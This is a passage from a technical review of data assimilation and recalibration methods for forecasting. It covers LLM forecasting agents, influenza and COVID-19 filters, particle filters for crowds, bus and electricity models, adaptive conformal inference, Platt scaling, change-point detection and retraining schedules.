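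Another experiment suggests more directly that the background, the forecasts an agent starts from, affected the results. All the agents started from the forecasts of the weakest one, Qwen3.6 Plus. None reached a score of zero by the end, although they received feedback showing that their scores were negative. Several could do much better from their own starting forecasts. By contrast, the filter in the earlier thermometer example, with a gain of 0.8, removed 99% of its starting error in three steps.

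One possible reason is the agents' notes. Goel and colleagues saw agents make overconfident mistakes because they treated their own earlier explanations and lessons as established facts. This resembles filter divergence. All three agents tested without memory did worse, however, so removing the notes is not the solution. With memory, an agent was less likely to abandon a sound forecast after a search that found only weak or outdated evidence. Tempering the old belief before each update, the counterpart of inflation, would keep the notes but make it easier for new evidence to outweigh them.

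Some questions also had a market on Polymarket, so GPT-5.5's forecasts can be compared with market prices over time. GPT-5.5 moved towards the right answer before the market did on the Super Bowl and on the second round of Portugal's presidential election. On Nepal's next prime minister, its updates came shortly after the market's, partly because its news archive lacked social media. It did much worse than the market on the Grammy awards and a British by-election. These are only a handful of cases, and anyone running a filter with the market price as its background would have needed to know beforehand whether GPT-5.5 would lead the market, follow it or do much worse on each question.

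Running several agents side by side does not automatically give a useful ensemble either. When three copies of DeepSeek V3.2 could each see the group's average forecast, their forecasts converged, even though their prompt included the fact that scoring rewarded information the group lacked. The forecasts of copies that ran separately drifted apart. The connected copies were about as accurate as the separate ones, so their convergence did not indicate greater accuracy.

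## What limits appeared when data assimilation was tried outside the Earth sciences?

Epidemics, crowds and electricity demand should suit a filter better than news events do, because researchers can simulate them step by step and measure part of what happens. Some attempts worked well, but in others the filter failed, or it tracked a total while getting the individuals wrong.

### Influenza in cities

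In 2012, Shaman and Karspeck applied a weather centre's method to influenza. *Application progress of ensemble forecast technology in influenza forecast*, a review, describes their system. It combines a version of the ensemble Kalman filter with the SIRS model, which divides a population of $N$ into susceptible people ($S$), infected people ($I$) and recovered people, who later become susceptible again:

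$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \frac{N-S-I}{L} - \frac{\beta S I}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\beta S I}{N} - \frac{I}{D}$$

Here $\beta$ is the transmission rate, $D$ the average length of an infection and $L$ the average length of immunity. The system uses new case data to correct an ensemble of 250 versions of the epidemic, then runs each forward with the model. In tests on New York City from 2003 to 2008, it generally predicted the timing of the peak accurately about seven weeks ahead, and the ensemble's spread helped to indicate how reliable a forecast was.

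*Forecasting influenza outbreak dynamics in Melbourne from Internet search query surveillance data* reports that later forecasts for 108 US cities predicted peak timing four to six weeks ahead, and that forecasts in Australia were similarly accurate. Such forecasts may not need a filter, since Nsoesie, Mararthe and Brownstein (2013), in *Forecasting Peaks of Seasonal Influenza Epidemics*, fitted a model of individual people by optimisation and forecast some peaks five to six weeks ahead.

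The timing of an influenza peak is easier to predict than its size. Suppose an infection lasts four days and cases are growing by 10% per day in a city of a million. That growth fits either a transmission rate of 0.7 with half the population susceptible or a rate of 0.35 with everyone susceptible. About 143,000 people would be infected before the peak if half were susceptible, and 286,000 if everyone were, but the larger outbreak would peak only about a week later.

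The model also assumes a single outbreak. *Comparison of Filtering Methods for the Modeling and Retrospective Forecasting* tested three particle methods and three ensemble filters on past seasons. In New York's 2007–08 season, which had one simple peak, all six methods predicted the peak more than three weeks ahead, and the particle methods fitted the data slightly better. The 2004–05 season had three overlapping outbreaks. Three weeks after the main peak, two of the particle methods still missed it and greatly overestimated the outbreak, while the basic particle filter and the ensemble filters got it right.

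### What a case count measures

The relation between infections and reported cases changes from week to week, whereas a thermometer's relation to temperature stays much the same. Suppose a city of a million people records 1,000 cases a week. If the observation operator assumes that doctors record one infection in 100, the filter estimates 100,000 new infections a week, enough to infect the whole city in ten weeks. If it assumes one in 20, the estimate is 20,000 a week. The US forecasts were sensitive to this scaling factor, and in some cities the estimated total of infections approached or exceeded the population.

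*Counteracting structural errors in ensemble forecast of influenza outbreaks* describes a partial remedy, which is to multiply the rate of influenza-like illness among patients by the share of laboratory tests that are positive for influenza. If 2,000 of every 100,000 patients have such symptoms and 30% of tests are positive, the result is 600. If worried people with colds then go to the doctor, doubling the rate of symptoms and halving the share of positive tests, the result is still 600. But if news coverage prompts people with influenza to see a doctor when they would otherwise have stayed at home, the result rises even though there are no more infections.

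In the 2012–13 influenza season, forecasts often indicated that the peak had passed while the observations were still rising. Shaman and colleagues attributed this partly to intense media attention, which may have inflated the observations. Many of these studies used data from Google Flu Trends, which estimated illness from web searches, so people could raise the estimates just by reading about influenza and searching for it.

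Reporting delays distort the estimate too. If infections double every week and reports arrive ten days late, a filter that treats the reports as current underestimates new infections by a factor of $2^{10/7}$, or 2.7. An engineer can correct for a constant delay by having the observation operator compare today's reports with infections from ten days ago. But if laboratories fall behind during a surge, the delay grows, which makes the epidemic appear to be slowing.

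### COVID-19 in a simulated city

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used ensemble filters to estimate undocumented infections in China, changes in transmission, and the effect of vaccination in Saudi Arabia. In *Inference in Epidemiological Agent-Based Models Using Ensemble-Based Data Assimilation*, Cocucci, Pulido and colleagues (2021) note that these studies all modelled population groups, as the SIRS model does. They instead applied the ensemble Kalman filter to an *agent-based model*, which simulates each person separately as an agent. Each agent has a household, a neighbourhood and one of seven health states, and can infect others through daily contacts.

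A Kalman filter cannot average "exposed" and "recovered", so Cocucci and colleagues ran it on counts. The filter corrected the number of people in each health state in each neighbourhood, as well as a contact rate for the whole city. The program then changed the health states of enough agents to match the corrected counts. If the simulation had 120 people in hospital and the corrected count was 100, 20 agents had to leave that state. One version chose agents at random and changed as few as possible. Another moved agents to neighbouring stages of the disease according to how long they had been in their current one. Both gave similar results.

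When the same model generated the artificial data, 100 ensemble members tracked the counts well, including counts of health states that the filter received no data on. They also tracked a slowly falling contact rate, most accurately near the epidemic's peak, when infections were most frequent. The filter needed no inflation because the random contacts kept the members from becoming too similar.

Matching the correct counts did not identify which people were sick. More than 90% of the simulated population matched the true health states when people were grouped by household size. The match for individuals was about the same as in simulations without assimilation, and slightly worse early in the epidemic. Many arrangements of sick and healthy people give the same totals, and the filter had no data to distinguish among them.

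Cocucci and colleagues then applied the system to Buenos Aires, using 400 ensemble members and 300,000 agents to represent about three million people. The estimates closely followed daily cases in all 15 districts and smoothed out the weekend dips in reporting. The filter had already used these data, so the close fit does not show how well it would forecast.

The estimated contact rate also reflected causes that the model left out. If people started wearing masks, for example, the filter would lower its estimate of the contact rate. Estimating several such parameters together did not work because their effects on the data were too similar. In a simulation, the filter also lowered the contact rate to compensate for wrong household sizes.

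Random testing can separate some of these causes. In another simulation, half of the mild infections produced no symptoms and never appeared in the case reports. The filter also received the results of daily tests on a random 1% of the population, which served as anchor observations. It estimated the hidden share fairly well, except at the start and end of the epidemic, when few people were infected.

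### Particle filters and crowds

In *Simulating Crowds in Real Time with Agent-Based Modelling and a Particle Filter*, Malleson, Minors and colleagues (2019) tried to track a simulated crowd crossing a station hall. The pedestrians walk at different speeds from three entrances to two exits, and a fast walker who catches up with a slow one passes on the left or the right at random. One run of the simulation served as the truth, and every 100 steps the filter received the position of every pedestrian with noise added.

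Ten particles were enough to track ten pedestrians. With 40 pedestrians, ten particles left some people far from their true positions in every particle, and the filter needed about 10,000 particles to reduce the error to a level similar to that with ten pedestrians. This was an easy test because the particles started with each person's entry time, maximum speed and destination, so the filter only had to estimate where people were and which way they had turned.

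Snyder, Bengtsson and colleagues had explained this kind of failure in *Obstacles to High-Dimensional Particle Filtering* (2008). A particle's likelihood is a product over all the independent observations, so small differences in fit multiply. If $v$ is the variance of the log-likelihood among the particles, and $v$ is large, the largest weight $w_{\max}$ among $n$ particles follows

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{w_{\max}}\right] \approx 1 + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{v}}$$

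When $v$ is much larger than $\ln n$, the right-hand side is close to 1 and a single particle holds nearly all the weight, which is called *particle collapse*. In their example, each variable has a background variance of 1 and its own observation with an error variance of 1. That gives an average $v$ of 2.5 per variable, or 500 for 200 variables. With 1,000 particles, the heaviest one typically holds about 86% of the weight. In their simulations, a state of 200 variables needed at least $10^{11}$ particles.

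To keep the largest weight the same, $\ln n$ must grow in proportion to $v$, so doubling the number of independent observations squares the number of particles needed. Malleson and colleagues expect a crowd of hundreds or thousands to need millions of particles. If the squaring rule held for their station, even 80 people would need about 100 million.

The formula depends on how strongly the observations separate the particles, and only indirectly on the number of variables, so more accurate observations make collapse worse. Tang and Malleson (2022), in *Data assimilation with agent-based models using Markov Chain sampling*, give an extreme example in which each mobile phone can move to any of eight network cells, and ten phones then report their cells. Even a particle that had every phone in the right place beforehand has a chance of only $8^{-10}$, about one in a billion, of matching all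 ten reports. Particles that miss any report get zero weight.

Resampling can also remove a particle that would have been right later. Suppose position readings have a standard error of 1 metre. One particle has a pedestrian heading for the correct exit but 3 metres behind their true position, because it simulated a delay that did not happen. Another has the right position but the wrong exit. The second gets about 90 ($e^{4.5}$) times the weight of the first, so resampling will probably discard the particle with the correct exit before the two routes separate. Ternes, Ward and colleagues (2022), in *Data assimilation and agent-based modelling*, found this kind of failure in a crowd simulation, where the filter discarded runs that would eventually have predicted the crowd well. They proposed filtering only some parts of the state.

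Adding random noise to the particles keeps them different from one another, but it also moves them away from the true state. When Malleson and colleagues doubled the noise setting from 0.25 to 0.5, errors rose substantially.

### Why a choice of exit has no average

An ensemble Kalman filter needs far fewer members, but it assumes that the states between two possibilities are possible too. Suppose a person is at one of two exits in a hall, at 0 and 40 metres, and half of the ensemble members represent each location. A phone signal then places the person at 30 metres, with a standard error of 20. The ensemble and the observation both have a variance of 400, so the gain is 0.5. Apart from random noise, the filter moves the members at 0 to 15 metres and those at 40 to 35, although the person can only be at an exit. Bayes' rule would keep both locations and raise the probability of the exit at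 40 metres from 50% to 73%.

$N$ people choosing between two exits can make $2^N$ combinations of choices, or about a million for 20 people. A Gaussian distribution has only one peak, which here lies in the middle of the hall.

Some observations are similarly ambiguous. A door sensor may detect that someone has passed without identifying the person. If ten people are in the room and three sensors each detect a different person, there are $10 \times 9 \times 8 = 720$ ways to match people to sensors.

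Counting people in each place avoids averaging two exits, as it did for the health states in Buenos Aires, but it works only when the counts are large. A Gaussian estimate for one place with a mean of 1 person and a standard deviation of 1 gives a 16% chance of a negative count. For 20 such places with independent errors, the chance of at least one negative count is 97%.

Another option is to estimate each person separately. In 2015, Wang and Hu resampled each agent's state on its own, which keeps the particles diverse but loses the correlations between people. *Data Assimilation Approach for Addressing Imperfections in People Flow Measurement Techniques* (Murata and Tanaka, 2024) gives every shopper in a virtual shopping centre a separate set of particles and weights them using anonymous counts of visitors to each shop. Estimates that ignore correlations can contradict such counts. If a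 counter shows that exactly one of ten people entered a shop, each has a 10% chance of being that person, but ten independent draws at 10% would put exactly one person in the shop only 39% of the time.

*Crowd flow forecasting via agent-based simulations with sequential latent parameter estimation* makes the problem smaller by using a map of crowd density to estimate a hidden parameter that governs the flow. Tang and Malleson still model individual agents, but they don't run particles forward in time. Their program starts with a complete history of every agent's actions and makes small changes to it. It accepts or rejects each change so that, over many steps, histories appear in proportion to their posterior probabilities.

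Tang and Malleson tested their method on predators and prey moving around a grid of 32 by 32 squares for 16 steps. At each step, the program had a 5% chance of receiving the number of predators in a given square, and the same chance for prey. Its estimates gave useful information about where the animals were, although Tang and Malleson judged this from a map and reported no error figure. Successive histories were very similar, so five million of them were equivalent to only about 420 to 1,000 independent samples. The present version works only for agents whose internal state fits into a few bytes.

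### A bus route that a particle filter could track

Kieu, Malleson and Heppenstall (2019) had more success with buses in *Dealing with Uncertainty in Agent-Based Models for Short-Term Predictions*. They generated artificial GPS data from a detailed simulation of a route with 20 stops and used two simpler models to predict the buses' positions. The simpler models left out the simulation's gradual changes in traffic and passenger numbers.

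Kieu and colleagues first fitted the simpler models to artificial data from earlier days. They then added a particle filter, which used the current day's positions and slightly varied the model's parameters at each update. The table gives the root-mean-square error in bus position for different settings of the detailed simulation:

| | No calibration | Calibration | Calibration and particle filter |
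|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest passenger demand | 302 | 102 | 24 |
| Highest passenger demand | 341 | 145 | 55 |
| Conditions do not change | 197 | 75 | 41 |
| Conditions change fastest | 235 | 102 | 49 |

Calibration alone worked well early in a journey, but its errors grew towards the end of the route. The filter reduced the error in every setting, even though its model was simpler than the one that produced the data.

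Data assimilation is much easier for a bus route than for a crowd. A route has few buses, each stays on a known line, and GPS identifies each one. A delay changes a bus's position gradually, whereas a pedestrian's choice of exit can send two particles in opposite directions.

### Lockdowns and burglaries

Governments are harder to model than buses. Oswald, Suchak and Malleson (2023), in *An agent-based model of the 2020 international policy diffusion*, simulated how 164 countries adopted COVID-19 lockdowns in March 2020. Some countries act on their own initiative, at random. Otherwise, country $i$ adopts a lockdown when the countries already in lockdown include enough similar ones:

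$$\frac{1}{18}\sum_{j=1}^{18} d_{ij} < s_i$$

The sum covers the 18 most similar countries in lockdown. The distance $d_{ij}$ combines differences in income and democracy with geographical distance, and $s_i$ is the country's threshold. Every five days, a particle filter compared 1,000 runs with the real list of lockdowns, measured by national school closures.

With about 4,000 particles, the filter cut the squared error in the estimated number of countries in lockdown, summed over the month, by roughly 30%. More frequent filtering helped further. But the filter hardly improved the estimates of which countries were in lockdown. During the critical days in mid-March, the model had only about 60% of countries in the right state. Oswald and colleagues attribute this to the model, because none of its runs did much better than the average, so resampling had no clearly better runs to select.

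The weights may be another reason. A run's weight appears to be the square of the share of countries it has right, so a run with 60% right counts only 1.44 times as much as one with 50%. If countries were independent and each had a 60% chance of being right, the likelihood ratio between those two runs would be more than 600. Like strong tempering, the weak weighting helps prevent particle collapse but discards most of the information about individual countries.

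The observations also included the true state of every country. Copying them into all the runs would have made the current state exactly right, which a filter that only selects among existing runs cannot do. Oswald and colleagues calibrated the model on the same month they used to test it, so the result does not show that the model could predict another policy or another crisis.

*Exploring data assimilation and forecasting issues for an urban crime model* (Lloyd, Santitissadeekorn and Short, 2016) avoided the problem of individual agents by replacing an agent-based model of burglary with differential equations for how attractive each area is to burglars and how many burglars are there. Malleson and colleagues object that a model simple enough for such equations gives up the main advantage of simulating individuals. Lloyd and colleagues also found that wide ranges of parameter values fitted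 simulated burglary data almost equally well but could lead to different forecasts.

### Electricity use in 5,000 accounts

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Model-Based Data Assimilation for Real-World Energy Consumption Forecasting*, worked with real hourly records from 5,000 utility customers in Tallahassee, Florida. A neural network predicted each customer's consumption in the next hour. They compared versions that used one, four or twelve hours of past data, first with the true data as input and then with each version running on its own forecasts:

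| Hours of input | Average error with true inputs | Average error on its own forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.340 kWh | 1.21 kWh |
| 4 | 0.320 kWh | 1.11 kWh |
| 12 | 0.318 kWh | 1.87 kWh |

The last column covers only selected customers. The version with the best one-hour forecasts performed worst when it ran on its own, so one-step accuracy was a poor guide to which model would drift least.

To correct the four-hour version, Hu and colleagues used the *ensemble score filter*. It borrows from diffusion models, which generate images by starting with random noise and removing it gradually. The *score* is the direction in which the probability density rises fastest. Diffusion models usually train a network to estimate it, but this filter calculates it directly from the forecasts $z_j$:

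$$s(z,\tau) = -\sum_j w_j\,\frac{z-(1-\tau)z_j}{\tau}$$

Here $\tau$ runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (no noise), and the weight $w_j$ is larger for forecasts close to the current sample $z$. The filter then adds a term for the new observations $y$:

$$s_{\text{post}}(z,\tau) = s(z,\tau) + (1-\tau)\,\nabla_z \log p(y \mid z)$$

The filter produces a new ensemble by following this combined direction from noise back to $\tau = 0$. Because the observations move the samples, none of the existing forecasts has to match all 5,000 customers.

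With 50 ensemble members and readings from a different quarter of the customers each hour, the filter kept the error far below that of the uncorrected forecast for 850 hours. It worked even when the neural network was trained on only a quarter of the usual data. The filter therefore tracked a large real system well with an imperfect learned model. However, the readings were real records with artificial noise of a known size added, so the observation errors assumed by the filter were correct by design. Hu and colleagues also did not compare the filter's estimates with the noisy readings alone.

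In another test, half of the readings passed through an arctangent function. The ensemble score filter had much smaller errors than an ensemble Kalman filter, and Hu and colleagues attribute this to the score filter's more flexible, non-Gaussian update. But consumption was scaled to between about 0 and 1, where the arctangent is only mildly curved. False correlations may have hurt the Kalman filter more than the curvature did, since the filter had 50 members for 5,000 customers and the researchers mention no localisation or inflation.

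### When people react to the forecast

The atmosphere does not respond to a weather forecast, but people may respond to a forecast of an epidemic, and so change the outcome. Suppose cases will double next week if the published forecast is for no growth, because nobody takes precautions, and will stay level if the forecast is for doubling. If the response between these points is linear, a forecast growth factor of $f$ produces an actual factor of

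$$g = 3 - f$$

A forecast of 1.5-fold growth would come true. But if the filter sets each new forecast to the growth it has just observed, which is a gain of 1, a forecast of 2 produces level cases, the next forecast of 1 produces doubling, and the forecasts alternate forever. With a gain of $K$, each update multiplies the forecast's distance from 1.5 by $1-2K$, so a gain of 0.5 reaches 1.5 in one step. The gain therefore has to account for how people respond to forecasts, as well as for the background and observation errors.

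Tests on past or simulated data cannot measure how people's reactions to a forecast change the outcome, because nobody in those data could read the forecast. Crime forecasts could have the same problem if police patrol a predicted hotspot, because the patrols may deter burglars or lead to more recorded crimes.

### The missing conditions

Weather forecasting has dynamics that researchers trust, frequent observations, a known observation operator, errors that are often close to Gaussian, and a system that ignores its forecasts. The other systems lacked different parts of this list:

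| | Trusted dynamics | Dense, frequent observations | Known observation operator | Near-Gaussian errors | No reaction to forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza in US cities | For a single outbreak | Weekly totals only | No | Roughly, for large counts | No |
| COVID-19 in Buenos Aires | Partly | Daily totals by district | No | For totals, not individuals | No |
| Simulated pedestrians | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
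| Simulated buses | Partly | Yes | Yes | Not required | Yes |
| Lockdowns | No | Yes | Yes | No | Uncertain |
| Burglaries | No | Only recorded crimes | Partly | No, for small counts | No |
| Electricity use | For an hour ahead | Yes, by design | Yes, by design | Uncertain | Not tested |

The pedestrian test's model and data were adequate, but it failed because its errors were not Gaussian. For buses and electricity, frequent readings of each bus or customer made up for flawed models of the dynamics. The influenza filters had much less data, but they had to estimate only a few numbers for each city, and a single outbreak usually follows a regular curve.

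## When the world changes, is assimilation better than recalibrating or retraining?

Assimilation is usually better when the state has moved or a known parameter has drifted, because a filter can adjust as soon as the next observation arrives. It works less well when its model cannot represent the change. An engineer can then *recalibrate*, which means adjusting the model's error bars or probabilities to match recent results without changing the model itself, or retrain the model on newer data.

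Five kinds of change could affect a model that forecasts a town's electricity demand from the weather:

| Change | Filter | Recalibration | Restart after detecting a change | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state moves under the same rules: a heatwave raises demand | Follows from the next reading | Can widen the error bars but does not find the new state | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| A parameter drifts: more homes install air conditioning, so each hot day adds more demand | Follows if the parameter is part of the state | Widens the error bars or removes an average bias | Has to restart again and again | Works if repeated often enough |
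| The rules change abruptly: a new tariff moves demand to the night | Slow, and only if a parameter can express the change | Corrects the error bars after enough outcomes | Works if the model can relearn from little data | Works once there is enough new data |
| The observations change: new meters read 2% too high | Follows the faulty meters unless it also estimates their bias | Fits the forecasts to the faulty readings | Notices a change but may blame the model | Learns the fault as if it were real demand |
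| The model has no variable for the cause: a data centre opens | Distorts other variables to fit the readings | Widens the error bars | Gives a warning | Learns a constant extra load, but needs a new input to predict changes in it |

To use the table, the engineer must know which change has happened. Different parameters, an added bias term or a modified model may all explain the same forecast error, according to a review of *digital twins*, which are simulations that stay linked to a real machine or building (*Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026)). For example, if the data centre opens in summer, a filter that estimates only the effect of air conditioning will raise that estimate to account for the extra demand. This will improve its summer forecasts, but in cool weather they will miss the data centre's demand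 again.

### Adaptive conformal inference

*Conformal prediction* builds error bars from a forecaster's past errors without assuming they are Gaussian. For a 90% interval, it finds the size that 90% of past errors stayed below and extends the interval that far on each side of the forecast. If the order of the errors carries no information, the interval contains the outcome about 90% of the time. A change in the world breaks this condition because the new errors then differ from the old ones.

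Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the interval after every outcome. Their method keeps a working miss rate $\alpha_t$, which sets the width of the next interval, and updates it by

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise.

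Suppose the target miss rate is 0.1, the step size is 0.02, and the past errors of a temperature forecast have a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The first interval is ±3.29 degrees. A miss changes the working rate by $0.02 \times (0.1 - 1) = -0.018$, to 0.082, which widens the next interval to ±3.48 degrees. A hit raises the rate by 0.002, to 0.102, which narrows the interval to ±3.27 degrees. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the rate stays level only if one forecast in ten misses.

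After six misses in a row, the working rate is −0.008. The method then issues an infinite interval, which cannot miss, so the rate has to rise again. It can never go far below 0 or, by the same argument, far above 1. This limits the total of all the updates, so for any sequence of outcomes,

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

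In the example, the right-hand side is $46/T$. After 1,000 forecasts, the miss rate must be between 5.4% and 14.6%, no matter how the world has changed. After 100 forecasts, it is only guaranteed to be below 56%.

The guarantee covers only this average. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out that correct long-run coverage does not ensure coverage at any particular time or make the intervals informative. A method that issued an infinite interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time would have 90% coverage but be useless. Misses can also cluster in the weeks that matter most. With the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, 23 forecasts in a row could miss before the interval became infinite.

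A large change can also make the intervals swing between finite and infinite widths. If the standard deviation of the temperature errors doubles to 4 degrees, the old interval misses 41% of the time. The right interval now extends 6.6 degrees each way. Only one in a thousand of the old errors exceeded that distance, so the working rate would have to settle at 0.001. A single miss would then lower it to −0.017 and make the next nine intervals infinite. Gibbs and Candès reduce this problem by also updating the list of past errors regularly.

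They tested the method on stock prices, using the latest 1,250 trading days to predict each day's volatility. The paper shows results for four of twelve stocks, chosen because a fixed miss rate clearly failed on them. With the adaptive rate, coverage over two-year periods stayed within the range expected from chance, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They also replayed the 2020 US presidential election, with about 3,000 counties reporting one time zone after another. Coverage with a fixed rate fell sharply when the time zone changed, while the adaptive rate kept it near 90%.

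The stock test divided each error by the model's predicted volatility. Without this step, coverage swung much more widely. Recalibration therefore works better when the model has already accounted for most of the change.

When the world is stable, strict control of the average makes some intervals worse. A perfectly calibrated forecaster that misses 10% of the time will miss about 100,000 times in a million forecasts, with a standard deviation of 300 from chance alone. In the example, adaptive conformal inference must keep the total within 46 of the target, so it has to make some intervals too wide or too narrow.

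Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, found where this cost begins. They require the average miss rate over $T$ forecasts to stay within a constant times $T^{-\beta}$ of the target. If the data are in fact stable, the smallest total error in the forecast-by-forecast coverage that a method can guarantee grows as

$$T^{\max(1/2,\;\beta)}$$

Up to $\beta = 1/2$, the requirement does not change how fast the error grows, because learning from limited data already causes an error of order $\sqrt{T}$. Above $1/2$, the requirement is the main source of error. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step size has $\beta = 1$, so its coverage keeps fluctuating however long it runs. Gui and colleagues achieve the best possible rate with ordinary conformal intervals, which they override only when the total is about to break the limit.

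### Refitting probabilities on recent outcomes

For event forecasts, the usual form of recalibration is *Platt scaling*, which adjusts each probability $p$ with two fitted numbers:

$$\operatorname{logit}\hat p = a\,\operatorname{logit} p + b$$

If $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 0, a 90% forecast becomes 75% and a 10% forecast becomes 25%, which corrects overconfidence. Changing $b$ raises or lowers all the probabilities together. An engineer fits both numbers to resolved questions and refits them as more outcomes arrive.

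Recalibration can greatly improve a badly calibrated forecaster, but it adds no information about which events will happen. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applied it to seven language models. Brier scores fell by 0.077 to 0.102 for the four models without special training on the task, but by at most 0.007 for the three trained ones. The models' ability to rank likely events above unlikely ones changed by at most 0.003, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

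A correction can also go out of date or suit only the forecaster it came from. Earlier research found that language models give probabilities too close to 50%, and corrected this by setting $a$ to $\sqrt{3}$, which turns 70% into 81%. When *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the same fixed value to a newer set of forecasts, the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Errors also differ by type of question. Murphy's forecaster was overconfident on questions from Polymarket but underconfident on those from an economic database, so Murphy also tried a separate offset for each source.

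Tiwari and colleagues refitted their correction in time order, using only questions that had resolved by the date of each forecast. The existing forecasts that they compared with language models already included this correction. Recalibrating those forecasts further with a more flexible probability map lowered their Brier score by only another 0.2%, far less than adding the new information in the language models' forecasts did.

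Choosing how much history to use trades speed against noise, as setting a filter's gain does. Gupta and Ramdas, in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, avoid a fixed window by adjusting $a$ and $b$ after each outcome, and an extended version of their method has a calibration guarantee for any sequence of outcomes. *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments* (2026) introduces algorithms that adapt to how much the world is changing. The best earlier methods with guarantees for any sequence were designed for the worst case and did no better when the world was stable.

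### Waiting for outcomes

Recalibration can use only forecasts whose outcomes are known. If events that a forecaster puts at 70% now happen only 60% of the time, about 100 of them have to resolve before the difference can be distinguished from chance. Tiwari and colleagues made no correction until 150 questions had resolved. An event forecaster that answers a few questions a month, each resolving after three months, could take years to collect that many.

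El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, studied what happens when each outcome arrives $\tau$ steps after the forecast. The update becomes

$$\alpha_{t+\tau} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

which is the same as running $\tau$ separate copies of the method in turn. For weekly forecasts that resolve after 13 weeks, there are 13 copies, and each learns from only four outcomes a year. With a step size of 0.02, even a year of constant misses would lower each working rate only from 0.1 to 0.028. Without the delay, that would take four weeks. The worst-case guarantee also weakens, from $46/T$ to about $598/T$.

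Whether a late outcome is still useful depends on how long errors persist. If errors in successive weeks have a correlation of 0.9, a 13-week-old error still has a correlation of 0.25 with the current one, but with a weekly correlation of 0.5 that figure is almost zero. In El Halabi and Brandt's simulations, the delay divided by the errors' persistence predicted performance well when the errors themselves were correlated over time. It predicted performance less well when only the size of the errors persisted, or when the system switched between regimes.

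Using one shared correction instead of separate copies creates another problem. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) notes that late outcomes can make the correction overshoot, because the system issues several forecasts before any outcome reflects an update. After a sudden change, the misses from 13 weeks of old forecasts would keep widening the intervals even if the first few updates had widened them enough.

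A filter can update a forecast before the outcome is known. If a forecaster is following a bill that comes to a vote in three months, each new count of supporters can change the estimate the same week. But the filter needs a model of how reliable such counts are and how support today relates to the final vote. Murphy's failed attempt to get useful likelihoods from a language model shows how hard it can be to build such a model for news reports. Recalibration doesn't need one, so it can still work when nobody can write a credible observation operator.

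### Detecting an abrupt change

A filter with a low gain, tuned for slow drift, responds too slowly to a sudden change, but a high gain makes its estimates noisy the rest of the time. *Change-point detection* lets the system keep a low gain until the data indicate a break. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) tracks a probability distribution over the time since the last change. After each observation, the method compares how well the data fit a continuation of the current period versus the start of a new one.

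Suppose there is a 1% chance of a change at each step. Without a change, innovations have a standard deviation of 1. After a change, they could be almost anything, with a standard deviation of 10. An innovation of 3 then gives an 8% probability that a change has occurred:

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.0381}{0.01 \times 0.0381 + 0.99 \times 0.0044} = 0.08$$

An innovation of 4 raises it to 74%. One faulty reading could produce the same result, so it helps to wait for the next few readings before restarting, although this doesn't help if the instrument stays faulty.

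In *Detecting and Adapting to Irregular Distribution Shifts in Bayesian Online Learning*, Li, Boyd and colleagues (2021) apply inflation only when they detect a change. They temper the old belief, so that the model forgets only part of what it has learned. The overconfident filter in the earlier worked example had a variance of about 0.01 and a gain of 0.01 after 100 steps. Tempering its belief by raising it to the power 0.01 would increase the variance to 1 and the gain to 0.5.

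Gradual change is harder to detect because each new observation differs only slightly from the last. *A Change Dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (2022) explains that methods which assume an instantaneous, complete change can respond poorly to a slow one. In simulated data, Mukin and colleagues' method for monitoring wear in a mechanical device detected abrupt faults without delay, but it detected gradual wear only after the wear exceeded the noise. In a real test that ran a device until it failed, noise triggered false change points, but the estimate of the device's remaining life stayed stable while the device was healthy, and the warning came in time.

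### How often to retrain

Retraining can change relationships that a filter holds fixed, but it needs enough data from after the change. Retraining too often uses more computation and can make forecasts fluctuate as the model fits recent noise.

Tests on real sales records suggest that the best interval depends on the data and on what the forecast is for. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) used models that each learn from many products at once:

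| Retail dataset | Best interval for single-value forecasts | Best interval for probabilistic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| M5 | 3–4 weeks | About 2 weeks |
| VN1 | 8–10 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The error bars therefore went out of date sooner than the forecasts. An engineer who retrains only when the average forecast gets worse could miss this, but recalibrating between training runs might correct the error bars with little effort.

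*Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) also found that engineers could retrain less often without losing accuracy. For some series, forecasts were most stable without any retraining. Retraining less often can cut computing costs by up to 75%. These results come from ordinary commercial data, so they do not show that a fixed schedule would work after a sudden break such as a new tariff.

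One alternative is to retrain when a detector finds a change. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) tested this in a 3,000-step simulation with abrupt changes at steps 200 and 1,500. After detecting each change, the system replaced its forecast model and reset the detector, which restored good control. Between each change and the replacement, the system used a model that no longer fitted.

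New data can also make a model forget useful older patterns, as ECMWF's correction network did when it was trained on data in chronological order. *Kalman Filter for Online Classification of Non-Stationary Data* deals with forgetting explicitly. It keeps most of a neural network fixed and treats the last layer's weights as a drifting state. A Kalman filter updates these weights after each labelled example, and the method learns how quickly to forget. This turns retraining into a form of parameter estimation, but unlike an ordinary filter, the method can't update until the correct labels arrive.

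### Combining the methods

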